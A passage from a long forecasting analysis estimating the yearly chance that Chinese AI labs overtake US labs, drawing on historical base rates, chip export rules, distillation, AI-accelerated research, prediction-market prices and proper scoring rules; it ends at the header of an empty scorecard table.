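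Reversals that were predicted but never happened are even easier to forget. In 1993, Brezis and colleagues wrote that "we may be seeing the United States overtaken by Japan", next to a table of income per head adjusted for prices. Japan never overtook the United States on that measure. The same table shows Britain passing the Netherlands between 1700 and 1820, and the United States passing Britain between 1870 and 1950. Two reversals in 279 years give a yearly chance of about 0.7 per cent. A forecaster who considered national economies comparable to AI labs would use that as the starting estimate for Chinese labs overtaking US labs in a given year.

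The TOP500 provides a test of this method. By June 2010, the United States had lost first place three times in 11.5 years of leading, which implies a yearly chance of 23 per cent. In its next 7.5 years of leading, it lost first place four times, which implies a yearly chance of 41 per cent. A forecaster using the earlier rate in 2010 would therefore have underestimated the chance by almost half, probably because China was becoming a serious competitor. The sample is small, so chance could explain much of the difference, but a long-run average does not account for a rise in the follower's resources.

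The speed of the race is harder to allow for. Memory-chip factories and leading supercomputers take years to build, while AI labs release new models every few weeks, so one could count reversals per new leader instead of per year. On the TOP500, first place passed from one machine to another 22 times, and 14 of those times it also passed to another country. But the ECI had about a dozen new records between September 2024 and June 2026, all of them American. If each had had a 14 in 22 chance of changing the country in the lead, a run like that would have been almost impossible, so faster releases have clearly not brought proportionally more reversals.

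A base rate also averages over narrow and wide leads. When a country took first place on the TOP500 with a machine no more than 1.5 times as fast as the previous leader, it kept the lead for 1.4 years on average, compared with 3.0 years when the margin was larger. Those averages correspond to a yearly chance of losing the lead of about 52 per cent for narrow leads and 28 per cent for wide ones, but they come from only four and nine cases respectively. Even a large margin does not guarantee that a country will keep the lead. The Earth Simulator was five times as fast as the American machine it displaced, a jump that TOP500 calls unparalleled in the list's history, but it was later overtaken.

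The American lead on the ECI in late 2026 was wide compared with the previous two years, so the chance for 2027 should be below the average rate. The random-walk model accounts for the size of the gap, but it relies on only two years of data. The historical cases are a useful check on the model because they include surprises that a short record may not.

About 10 per cent is a reasonable starting point for the probability that Chinese labs will lead at any time in the year, before adjusting for the current gap. It is close to the results from the US-China supercomputer comparison, the spaceflight record and the Jeffreys prior. The industrial cases deserve less weight because market share depends heavily on price and factory capacity. The 34 per cent from the full TOP500 is too high for this purpose because it includes Japan and lead changes in both directions.

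| Case | Measure | Years observed | Reversals | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, all countries | Fastest machine on the TOP500 | 33.5 (1993–2026) | 14 | 34% |
| Supercomputers, American losses to any country | Same | 19 with the US first | 7 | 31% |
| Supercomputers, American losses to China | Same, ignoring other countries | 26.5 with the US ahead of China | 3 | 11% |
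| Human spaceflight | Longest single flight | 30.7 (1961–1991) | 4 | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | Number of warheads | 42 (1949–1991) | 1 | 2% |
| Memory chips | DRAM sales | 55 (1970–2025) | 2 | 4% |
| Solar cells | Yearly production | 30 (1995–2025) | 2 | 6% |
| Electric cars | Yearly sales in each country | 14 (2011–2025) | 1 | 7% |
| Research in 64 technologies | Share of most-cited papers (ASPI) | 16 | 53 of 60 American leads lost | 13% |
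| National economies | Income per head | 279 (1700–1979) | 2 | 0.7% |
| AI models | Epoch Capabilities Index | About 4 (2023–2026) | 0 | 10% (Jeffreys) or 17% (Laplace) |

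## Forces that could widen or close the gap

Using a base rate of about 10 per cent means assuming that the coming year will resemble past ones, so a forecaster needs a reason to think conditions have changed before moving away from it. The enormous American advantage in chips, for example, already existed in the years when the gap on the ECI mostly stayed between 3 and 11 points. Any trend drawn through those years already includes that advantage, so adjusting for it again would count it twice.

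Between late 2025 and late 2026, AI began to speed up research at Anthropic, American labs made distillation harder, and the US government restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. All three changes favour the United States. The table gives a rough judgement of each force, including those that would help China.

| Force | Effect on the yearly chance of a Chinese lead | How fast it acts | Could it matter within twelve months? |
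|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap following and efficient training | Raises it a little | Continuously | Yes, but the trend already includes it |
| Many capable Chinese labs | Raises it a little | At each release | Yes, but the trend already includes most of it |
| American advantage in computing power | Lowers it | Over years | Yes, but the trend already includes most of it |
| Measures against distillation | Lower it | Within months | Yes |
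| US rule on rented chips | Lowers it | Three months to a year | Yes, mainly from mid-2027 |
| AI-assisted research in US labs | Lowers it, perhaps a lot | Within months | Yes |
| Withheld American releases | Raise it | Five months to a year | Only if nearly all the leading labs stop |
| A Chinese release between two American ones | Raises the any-time chance, hardly changes the year-end chance | Overnight | Only if the gap is already small |
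| A new Chinese training method | Raises it | Overnight, once a lab has it | Yes, but it is unlikely |
| Chinese secrecy or export controls | Lower the chance that published scores show a lead | Within months | Yes, slightly |

### Why followers can stay close

A lab that goes first has to pay for all its failed experiments. A lab that follows can skip many of those failures, because the leader's product shows what is possible and papers often show how to do it. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) credits China's progress to this "fast following" and to better algorithms. Some experts put the American lead at three years or more in October 2022. By July 2026 it seemed to be down to weeks, though most of the measured lags were still in months.

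Scarcity may have helped too. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Chinese labs narrowed the gap with less computing power by being more efficient. They also have much less money. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. They probably could not have stayed within about seven months of the frontier with so few resources without getting more out of each chip.

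Efficiency gains are a difficult way to take the lead because rivals can adopt the same methods. 祁 points out that American companies have absorbed DeepSeek's methods, and that some OpenAI and Google models now compete on cost as well as ability. A published technique that halves the cost of training helps every lab, and it may help the labs with the most chips more than others.

Following also gets harder as the gap closes, because a lab that has caught up has nobody left to follow. This is consistent with the ECI, on which the gap has shrunk several times but never reached zero. The ease of following explains well why Chinese labs stay close, but it gives little reason to expect them to overtake US labs.

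### Distillation and the measures against it

Distillation is the most disputed way of following the leading labs. 祁 explains that the most valuable training data for an agent is now the record of how a strong model read through a large program, found the fault, ran tests and corrected its own mistakes, rather than the finished code. A lab that can collect millions of these records from the best model needs fewer chips to train a good model.

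In February 2026 Anthropic said that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. In September it described similar activity on a larger scale. These figures come from Anthropic's own investigation and don't measure how much the Chinese models improved, and 祁 notes that the Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only explanation for their progress.

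The best evidence on how much Chinese labs rely on distilling American models comes from what happened when distillation got harder. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.ai had been relying heavily on American models. But this is only one anonymous source, and "partly" could mean a small or large share of the delay.

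Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with roughly 3 trillion planned for GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Design improvements like this may replace a shortcut that a lab has lost.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, brings it closer to the stronger model but seldom past it. Blocking distillation should therefore affect the size of the gap more than the chance of Chinese labs overtaking US labs. It still lowers that chance, because a lab that starts further behind the frontier needs more luck with its own methods to pass it.

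### Many labs, few chips

Gul makes the best case that having many labs helps China. If one or two fail, the others are still near the frontier, and the next strong model may come from a company that nobody was watching. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text that OpenRouter processed. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026.

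More labs mean more chances of producing a leading model, but each additional lab helps less. Suppose the labs' best models of the year vary around the same average score on the ECI, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of four labs would then be expected to score about 2 points above that average, and the best of twelve about 3.3 points above it, so the eight extra labs add little more than a point. The real gain is probably smaller, because the newcomers surely compete with the first four for chips and staff, and they may not be as good.

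Gul also suggests that a single Chinese company may never beat the Americans on every measure, and that different companies will lead in different skills, as ByteDance has done in video. That could matter a great deal commercially, but a forecasting question about whether a Chinese lab has the best general model would still resolve as no.

### Computing power

Epoch AI estimated from customs records where advanced AI chips went, since nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) ("The US alone takes over 70 per cent of global AI computing power") reports that the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 per cent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. By the same estimates, China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, so its average chip is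 roughly half as powerful as everyone else's.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts by buyer instead and gives an even lower figure. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and their share had been falling. The two estimates differ in method and date, but both show a very large American advantage.

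Chinese chips won't make up the shortfall in computing power in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. LongCat 2.0 shows that a lab can train a respectable model on Chinese hardware, though not necessarily the best one.

Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world total was about 20 million, so the 5 per cent that Chinese companies own comes to about 1 million. Rented chips could therefore provide between two-fifths and nine-tenths of the computing power available to them. The upper end seems implausible, but losing even two-fifths would hurt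 these companies.

A slowdown in the growth of US labs' computing power might help China later in the decade, but probably not in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only while others still use most of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their computing power could grow no faster than chip production.

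### The rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026, the US government restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply these chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need a licence for most shipments of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not for shipments to American companies there.

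The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or nearly 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of the same speed. Spreading the work over several sites doesn't avoid the threshold if the sites are networked to act as one.

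The rule could be weaker than it looks. Officials will judge licence applications case by case. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, so a company that runs both recommendation systems and language models might be tempted to pass off language-model work as recommendation work. The government is taking comments until 19 January.

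American chip policy also changes direction often. In January 2026, the government stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to review them case by case under strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in guidance that they needed licences for chips going to Chinese-owned companies, even outside China. Forecasts for 2027 should allow for another change.

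The Chinese labs seem worried. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule could also delay Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's figure is a worst case from anonymous sources, but it is the closest thing to a forecast from inside a leading Chinese lab.

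If Moonshot is right, it would lose more than half of its chance of taking the lead. If each major release has a 4 per cent chance, two releases in a year give about 8 per cent and one gives 4. The later model would also have to beat a higher score, since the best score on the ECI rises by about 7 points in six months even at the old pace. How much of this loss falls in 2027 depends on the models already in progress, since a model due in February has probably done most of its training, while one due in September has not.

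### AI-assisted research in American labs

The newest reason to expect a wider gap is that AI has started to speed up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

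Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The public can't check much of the other evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions make forecasting harder, and they are a small example of how fewer ideas are reaching the labs that are behind.

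The most dramatic conclusion is Cotra's (2026) guess, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that AI has multiplied researchers' work by about ten. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' work and the computing power to test ideas. If the two matter equally, AI must have multiplied researchers' work by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra's guess is higher because it allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve. The pace could keep rising if each better model speeds up work on the next. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR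 found no obvious bottleneck to prevent this over the next year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas will also buy more chips to test them. The post uses a simple formula:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. So when both double, AI's direct contribution is less than half of the acceleration, and the extra chips account for the rest. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because labs use research compute for experiments rather than for the final training run.

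Tadepalli's version is arguably worse for China's chances of closing the gap. If faster research needed only a good enough model, Chinese labs would get the same speedup a few months later from their own models. If it also needs many more chips for experiments, chip restrictions will keep them from getting the full speedup.

The ECI gap in public scores grew by only one point, from 4.2 in November 2025 to 5.2 in August 2026, even though Anthropic was supposedly moving at double speed. One explanation is that its fastest progress was in unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9, which explains only a little of the discrepancy. Chinese labs probably sped up as well, partly by learning from better American models. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2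 set a new record, about 12 points above the summer's best model, which looks much closer to the pace METR described.

Even if Chinese labs get the same boost after a delay, the gap in points will grow, because the same lag amounts to more points when the leader moves faster. If the lag stayed at six months and the leader sped up from 14 points a year to 28, the gap would double from 7 points to 14.

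The effect on a forecast can be large. With a gap of 12 points and a spread of 8 points a year, the wider of the two used in the random-walk model, China has a 13 per cent chance of leading at some point in the year if there is no drift. If the gap tends to widen by 5 points a year, the chance falls to 5 per cent. If the American pace doubled and China did not respond, the chance would fall to almost nothing, but the record up to August is a good reason not to assume that will happen.

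### If American labs held back

Chinese labs could also take the lead if US labs slowed down or stopped. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about two months later, so the call has had little visible effect so far. New regulation, a court order or an agreement between labs could have a larger effect.

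A slowdown would put China ahead only if it covered nearly all the leading American labs. When Anthropic suspended its best models in June 2026, the gap on the Intelligence Index fell only from 16 points to 12. If the suspension had lasted until Kimi K3 arrived in July, Kimi would have ranked second instead of third. By December no Chinese model was in the top eleven. A court order against one company, or a rule that delays one model, would therefore do very little to put China ahead.

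A pause of a month or two in American releases could matter only if the gap were already small. If American labs released nothing new after December 2026, Chinese labs would need about a year to catch up on the ECI at their recent pace of 14 to 16 points a year. They might catch up faster on the Intelligence Index. Moonshot gained 11 points on the index's old tests in the three months between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and at that rate it would close an 18-point gap in about five months. But it would have no new American models to learn from during that time.

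An agreement to slow down among American labs alone seems unstable, since they would have a strong reason to abandon it as a Chinese competitor caught up. If Chinese labs joined, they would presumably have to slow down too. If a slowdown does cause a reversal, it will more likely be because American labs keep their best models for internal use. China could then lead among public models while the best model in the world was still American.

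Such unreleased models normally work against a Chinese lead. A lab that already has a stronger model can respond quickly when a competitor takes first place, so a strong Chinese model released between two American ones is less likely to stay ahead for the four weeks that Part A of the model question requires. In early December, the gap on the Intelligence Index was 18 points, too large for good timing alone to have put a Chinese model in the lead for even a day.

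### A new training method

A discovery could overturn all of this, and trend lines can't predict one. Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how large a jump can be. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's calculation, from its own index, that progress sped up to between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier pace. At those rates, two months brought between a little under four and about 8.6 months of progress.

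At 14 points a year, 8.6 months of progress equals about 10 points on the ECI. A Chinese jump of that size would have put China ahead in August 2026, when it was 5.2 points behind. The same jump would probably have fallen short in December, because Claude Fable 5.2 was about 17 points above Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably not made up 7 of them.

No one knows where the next such method will come from. Labs find new methods by running experiments, and American labs can run far more of them. Chinese labs have more reason to look for methods that work without many chips, and more Chinese labs than American ones are looking. A forecaster should assign a few per cent to a Chinese lab taking the lead this way, even when the trend implies almost no chance of it, because this is the only route on the list that doesn't depend on an American mistake.

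### A lead that nobody could measure

A Chinese lab might also take the lead without outsiders finding out. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported within a week of Kimi K3's launch that Beijing was considering tighter controls on AI technology. A draft of the controls followed in October. Labs would need permission to publish the weights of new models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína szigorítja az AI-technológiák exportját* (2026) ("China tightens exports of AI technologies"). This rule would cover GLM-5.5 at its planned size, but not GLM-5.4.

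The draft would delay downloads more than test scores. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which evaluators can use to test a model. Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day Moonshot put it online, twelve days before the weights came out. But the results of some private tests could arrive late or not at all, because evaluators with secret questions are warier of sending them to a Chinese company's servers than of running the model on their own.

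China's supercomputer centres stopped submitting results around 2021, and at least one reversal probably went unrecorded. AI companies have more reason to publish, because they sell access to their models and ranking first brings customers. A lab with the world's best model would want people to know, unless the government ordered it to keep quiet or it preferred to use the model itself first, as some American labs do. The chance of an unpublished lead justifies a slightly lower probability for a question that depends on published scores than for a real Chinese lead.

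## What forecasters and markets have said, and how to score them

Other people's forecasts are also evidence, since traders or forecasting crowds may know something that a trend line leaves out. The closest match to the question is Polymarket's bet on whether a Chinese model will hold sole first place on Arena's overall text ranking at any time in 2026. A Yes share that costs 8 cents and pays a dollar implies a chance of roughly 8 per cent, because anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying.

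The price of the year-end contract was about 14 cents in late April 2026. On Polymarket, it was between 8 and 9 cents in mid-May, 12 cents by 3 June, and 6 or 7 cents later that month. The May price was roughly consistent with the price of a similar question with an earlier deadline. According to Orrery, the chance of a Chinese model reaching first place by 30 June was 2 per cent on 18 May. If the chance is the same every day, 2 per cent over those 43 days implies about 10 per cent over the 227 days to the end of the year, compared with the 8 cents traders were paying.

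Moonshot released Kimi K3 sooner than many people had expected. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other observers had not expected a Chinese model so close to the frontier for another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. These were guesses about when a Chinese lab would come close to the frontier, not when it would lead, and they are hard to score because they gave dates without probabilities.

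The available prices for the months after the release are for related questions. 罗 and 郑 (2026), in *Kimi K3发布后，市场预测Anthropic年底估值达1.5万亿美元的概率下跌11个百分点* ("After Kimi K3's release, the market's odds of a $1.5 trillion Anthropic valuation by year end fall 11 points"), reported that those odds had dropped to 67 per cent on Polymarket by 17 July. Traders evidently thought Kimi K3 would hurt Anthropic's business, but a cheap model can hurt a competitor without being the best model. On 29 July, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed DeepSeek at 2 cents to be first on Arena on 31 December, against 12 cents for Google and 9 cents for OpenAI.

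Chinese companies did no better in Kalshi's narrower market on which company will lead the coding section of LiveBench at the end of the year. In late August, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) ("The battle for the AI coding crown: Kalshi and experts disagree on the champion") reported that nobody was bidding for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu. On 13 October, 商傳媒 reported that Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70 per cent chance of having the best model at the end of that month, Anthropic 23, Meta 3.5 and OpenAI less than 1, which left about 3 per cent for all other companies, including the Chinese ones.

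Two older forecasts came from crowds who weren't betting money. Members of the RAND Forecasting Initiative put the chance of a Chinese model reaching Arena's top three within a year at 27 per cent on 31 October 2024 and 24 per cent on 23 November. DeepSeek-R1 reached the top three two months later. The Metaculus crowd gave an 83 per cent chance that China would have a frontier lab before 2026, on a question by dschwarz and will_aldred that also resolved yes. Both questions set a much lower bar than overtaking the United States, so neither number can be used as the probability of that happening.

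### Why small markets are weak evidence

Polymarket's price was at 12 cents on 3 June, and traders had exchanged $22 in the previous 24 hours. The price later fell to 6 or 7 cents. Traders may have been responding to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic announced on 9 June, or one or two people may have moved the price. The largest of 25 consecutive trades in June was worth $164. The market had attracted 140 traders by late May, according to Polymarket, and 195 a few weeks later.

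Traders also had little financial reason to spend a week studying Chinese AI labs to correct a mistaken price. Suppose a trader was sure in early June that the true chance was 6 per cent, not 12. With $1,000, the trader could have bought about 1,136 No shares at 88 cents each, for an expected profit of $68 after seven months. The actual profit would have been smaller, because an order of that size would have moved the price.

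Prices with no trading behind them can be meaningless. On Orrery's page from 29 July, five placeholders with names like "Company B" were each priced at 50 cents, although only one company can win. Fifty cents is presumably the midpoint between no bid and an offer at a dollar. A less obvious case is from May, when Orrery's *Will DeepSeek have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* listed DeepSeek alone at 10 cents, above the 8 cents for any Chinese company. DeepSeek needed only a tie in that market, which could explain some of the difference. But Orrery's *Will Microsoft have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* also listed Microsoft at 10 cents, and nobody had bet on Microsoft.

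Questions with a near deadline attract far more money. A Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had a volume of $1.9 million, about 76 times that of the Chinese-company market at the time. Those prices are more trustworthy, but they provide little information about China because its companies account for only a small remaining share of the probability.

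Even in a busier market, prices can differ from the forecasts of people who have studied the same question. On Kalshi's coding question, traders were offering almost 60 cents for Anthropic in August, while the median forecasts of an eight-member panel were 35 per cent for Anthropic and 36.7 per cent for OpenAI. The panel also gave 9.5 per cent to companies that Kalshi hadn't listed. One of those was Abacus.AI, whose fine-tune of Kimi K3 ranked fifth, four places above Kimi K3 itself.

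Low prices can also stay too high for months, even when traders know they are too high. Betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small gain. Suppose a Chinese lead is impossible, the deadline is a year away, and a Yes share costs 4 cents. A trader can buy No for 96 cents and collect a dollar at the end of the year, a return of 4.2 per cent. A savings account at 4 per cent pays almost as much, with no risk of a dispute over the rules. So traders have little reason to push the price below about 4 cents, even though the true chance is zero.

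More generally, a trader who thinks the true chance is p will buy No against a Yes price of y only if

(1 − p) / (1 − y) > 1 + R

where R is the return that the trader could get elsewhere by the deadline. On 18 May, with y at 0.08 and 227 days to go, a trader who could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere would have bought No only if p was below 5.7 per cent. A trader who wanted 10 per cent a year, to make up for the risk, would have needed p to be below 2.3 per cent. The price of 8 cents is therefore compatible with sceptics who believed the chance was 3 or 5 per cent and left their money where it was. The effect shrinks as the deadline approaches (with a month left and interest at 4 per cent, the floor is about a third of a cent), and it would mostly disappear if the site paid interest on open bets.

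Some buyers may also just enjoy a cheap long shot. Twelve of those 25 trades in June were purchases of Yes shares, and ten of the purchases cost $7 or less.

### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared distance between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

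The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Zero is again the best score, but worse forecasts score further below zero. The table shows how three forecasts of a Chinese lead score under each outcome.

| Forecast | Brier, China leads | Brier, China doesn't lead | Log, China leads | Log, China doesn't lead |
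|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 40% | 0.3600 | 0.1600 | −0.92 | −0.51 |

The Brier and log scores differ most on forecasts close to zero. If a Chinese lab does take the lead, forecasts of 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent get almost the same Brier score, 0.96 and just under 1. Their log scores are −3.9 and −6.9, and a forecast of exactly zero scores minus infinity. The log score suits people who think forecasters should be penalised very heavily for calling something impossible when it then happens.

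On RAND's question about the top three, one member put the chance at 4 per cent when the consensus was about 27. If the member's 4 per cent and the later consensus of 24 had both stayed unchanged until DeepSeek-R1 reached third place, the member's Brier score would have been 0.92 and the consensus score 0.58.

Both rules reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The expected Brier score is

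q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's stated probability, p, does not affect q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Some scoring rules look sensible but are improper. Suppose the score were the absolute difference between p and o, rather than its square. Someone who believes the chance is 10 per cent would then expect a score of 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p, or 0.1 + 0.8p. That is smallest when p is zero, so the forecaster would expect to do best by calling a Chinese lead impossible. Prizes can also distort forecasts scored by a proper rule. If only the top forecaster in a large contest wins anything, an exaggerated forecast may offer the best chance of winning.

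### How little one question proves

Suppose one forecaster gives a Chinese lead a 5 per cent chance and another gives it 10, and the true chance is 5. If China doesn't take the lead, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.01, so the 5 per cent forecaster is ahead by 0.0075. If China does take the lead, the scores are 0.9025 and 0.81, and the 10 per cent forecaster is ahead by 0.0925. On average, the 5 per cent forecaster has an advantage of

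0.95 × 0.0075 − 0.05 × 0.0925 = 0.0025

But luck matters far more than this on any one question. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.1 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.0218, almost nine times the average advantage. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0218/√n. The advantage equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, when

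n = (2 × 0.0218 / 0.0025)² ≈ 304

So it takes about 300 independent questions to tell these two forecasters apart, and even then the measured advantage would fall short of the threshold about half the time. With the log score, the same calculation gives about 380 questions.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance that Chinese labs will take the lead in a given year, and another gives 10 per cent. The 5 per cent forecaster will score better if Chinese labs don't take the lead, which has a 90 per cent chance of happening even if the 10 per cent forecaster is right. That result would multiply the odds that the 5 per cent forecaster is right by only 0.95/0.90, about 1.06. A Chinese lead would double the odds that the 10 per cent forecaster is right, which is stronger evidence but still far from proof.

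Larger disagreements between forecasters take fewer questions to settle. If the true chance is 10 per cent, about 16 independent questions are enough to distinguish a forecaster who says 10 per cent from one who says 40. A track record can therefore show that someone is badly wrong about China long before it can show whether a careful forecaster should have said 5 or 10 per cent.

### Getting more evidence out of a year

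An obvious remedy is to ask more questions. Three measures (Arena, the Intelligence Index and the ECI) and twelve month-ends would give 36 forecasts a year instead of one. The trouble is that one strong Chinese model in March could settle most of them at once. A standard formula for the number of independent questions that n related ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the results. If ρ is 0.5, the 36 forecasts are worth fewer than two independent ones, and reaching 300 would take about 150 years. At a correlation of 0.2, they are worth 4.5. Extra questions help more when they have different causes, such as whether a Chinese lab will lead in video generation or whether the American rule on rented chips will survive the year. For questions that do share a cause, the simplest precaution is to average them into one score before comparing forecasters.

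Questions about the size of the gap are more informative than questions about who is ahead, because their answers are rarely almost certain in advance. If one forecaster expects an American lead of 8 points on the ECI at the end of the year, with a standard deviation of 4, and another expects 16 points with a standard deviation of 8, both give China a 2.3 per cent chance of being ahead. A question about who is ahead therefore can't distinguish between them. But the first gives a 69 per cent chance that the American lead will be under 10 points, and the second gives 23 per cent. If the lead turns out to be 14 points, their Brier scores on that question are 0.48 and 0.05 respectively.

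The weakness of gap questions is that a publisher can change the gap by changing its tests, as Artificial Analysis did in October. Epoch AI's recalculations have had smaller effects so far.

A score also means more when compared with a benchmark. The base-rate forecast of about 10 per cent is a good benchmark because anybody can make it without knowing anything about this year's models. If China doesn't take the lead, a forecaster who said 4 per cent scores 0.0016, and the benchmark scores 0.01. The difference of 0.0084 is less misleading than the ratio, an 84 per cent improvement that makes one unsurprising result look like great skill. On an any-time question, the benchmark also has to fall as the deadline approaches, to about 5 per cent by the middle of the year. Otherwise forecasters get credit for lowering their forecasts simply because less time remains.

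An easy benchmark can flatter a forecaster too. Metaculus's baseline score compares a forecast with a coin toss. For a question that ends as a yes, it is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), so 50 per cent earns nothing and certainty earns 100. On the question about a Chinese frontier lab, the community's baseline score was 25.5, according to the page for the question by dschwarz and will_aldred. Its peer score, which compares it with the other forecasters, was only 5.1. (The scales differ slightly, but not by enough to explain that.)

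### Scoring forecasts that change

When people update their forecasts, each day's forecast needs a score, and the daily scores are then averaged. On any-time questions, averaging only over the days the question is open can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the only chance of a Chinese lead in 2027 is a model due on 31 January, and that chance is 10 per cent. If the model takes the lead, the question closes and the January forecasts determine the whole average. If it fails, they count for only 31 of 365 days, and the forecaster can safely say zero for the other 334. A forecaster who wants the best expected Brier score should then say 57 per cent in January, because a forecast that is too high adds little to the full-year average if the model fails.

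The solution is to divide by the question's full planned length in both cases and give every day after an early yes the same fixed score, such as zero. January then has the same weight whatever happens, and 10 per cent is again the best forecast.

Metaculus seems to do something like this. A steady forecast of 83 per cent would earn 73 baseline points if only the days before the answer counted, nearly three times the community's actual score of 25.5. But the question ended 364 days into a planned 946, and multiplying 73 by 364/946 gives 28, which is close to the community's score. Lower forecasts in the early months could account for the remaining difference.

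### A scorecard for 2027

A forecaster can easily apply these remedies with a small scorecard by writing down a probability for every cell before 1 January 2027. The percentages in the table are the benchmark forecasts to beat.

| Event | By or on 30 June 2027 | By or on 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
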